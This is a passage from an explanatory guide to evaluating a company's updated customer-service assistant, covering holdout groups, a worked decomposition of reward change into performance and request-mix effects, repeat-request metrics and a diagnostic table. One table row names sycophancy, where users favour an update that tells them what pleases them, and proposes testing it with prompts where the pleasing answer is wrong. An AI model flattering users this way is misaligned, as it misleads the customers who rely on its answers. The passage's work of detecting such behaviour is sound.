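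The company can check its forecasts by running the same tests on a random sample of real conversations each week. It can compare the results with those from the group of customers it keeps on the old assistant over the same period. Simply comparing the weeks before and after a release could mislead, because misbehaviour rates can change while the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this.

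Average reward can rise simply because customers send fewer hard requests. With $w_g$ again the share of messages in group $g$, $a_g$ now the average reward there, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for the release date and today, the change in the overall average is

$$A_1-A_0=\sum_g w_{g,0}\,(a_{g,1}-a_{g,0})+\sum_g (w_{g,1}-w_{g,0})\,a_{g,1}.$$

The first sum is the change in the assistant's performance on the original mix, and the second is the effect of the new mix. Suppose the reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. At release, 30 per cent of messages are hard, and the assistant averages 0.50 on those and 0.90 on the rest. Six months later, only 10 per cent are hard, and it averages 0.45 on those and 0.89 on the rest. The overall average has risen from 0.78 to 0.846, although the assistant has become worse at both kinds of message. On the original mix, the average would have fallen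 to 0.758.

The company can check each month whether requests are getting easier by giving a sample of customers' opening messages to an unchanged copy of the starting model and having staff judge the answers. If the copy's accuracy rises, the messages have become easier for it. Opening messages are best because the current conversation hasn't influenced them, though customers' past experience with the assistant may have.

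Abandonment and conversation length are ambiguous by themselves. A customer who stops replying may have fixed the router or given up, and a longer conversation may contain a useful clarifying question or three failed attempts. Repeated questions help distinguish these cases. The company should count a request as repeated if the same customer raises the same problem again within about two weeks, by chat or phone. If conversations get shorter and repeats fall, customers are probably getting solutions faster, but if repeats rise, they are probably giving up.

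For these comparisons, the company should assign each customer, not each conversation, to the old or the new assistant. Otherwise, a customer who got a bad answer from one version could ask again and get the other, and the company wouldn't know which version was at fault.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is lower on trial messages than on the archive | A harder mix, or worse answers within each group | Weight the archive's group scores by the trial's shares. If the result matches the trial score, the mix explains the drop. |
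| Average accuracy rises but hard prompts get worse | Answers cut off at the limit, or training that favoured easier prompts | Raise the length limit, then vary the prompts and the algorithm separately. |
| Single-attempt accuracy rises but pass@k falls | Lost solutions, or lucky guesses by the starting model | Read the starting model's rare correct answers to see whether the reasoning is sound. |
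| Replayed histories go well but live conversations go badly | Trouble with its own earlier replies, or changes in what customers ask | Have both assistants answer both sets of histories. |
| Users like the update but expert testers are uneasy | Sycophancy, or an unfamiliar but harmless style | Use prompts where the pleasing answer is wrong. |
| Average reward rises after release | Better answers, fewer hard requests, or errors in the reward model | Recalculate on the original mix, then have staff compare old and new answers without knowing which is which. |
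| Conversations get shorter | Faster solutions, or customers giving up | Compare repeated questions and phone calls with those of customers on the old assistant. |
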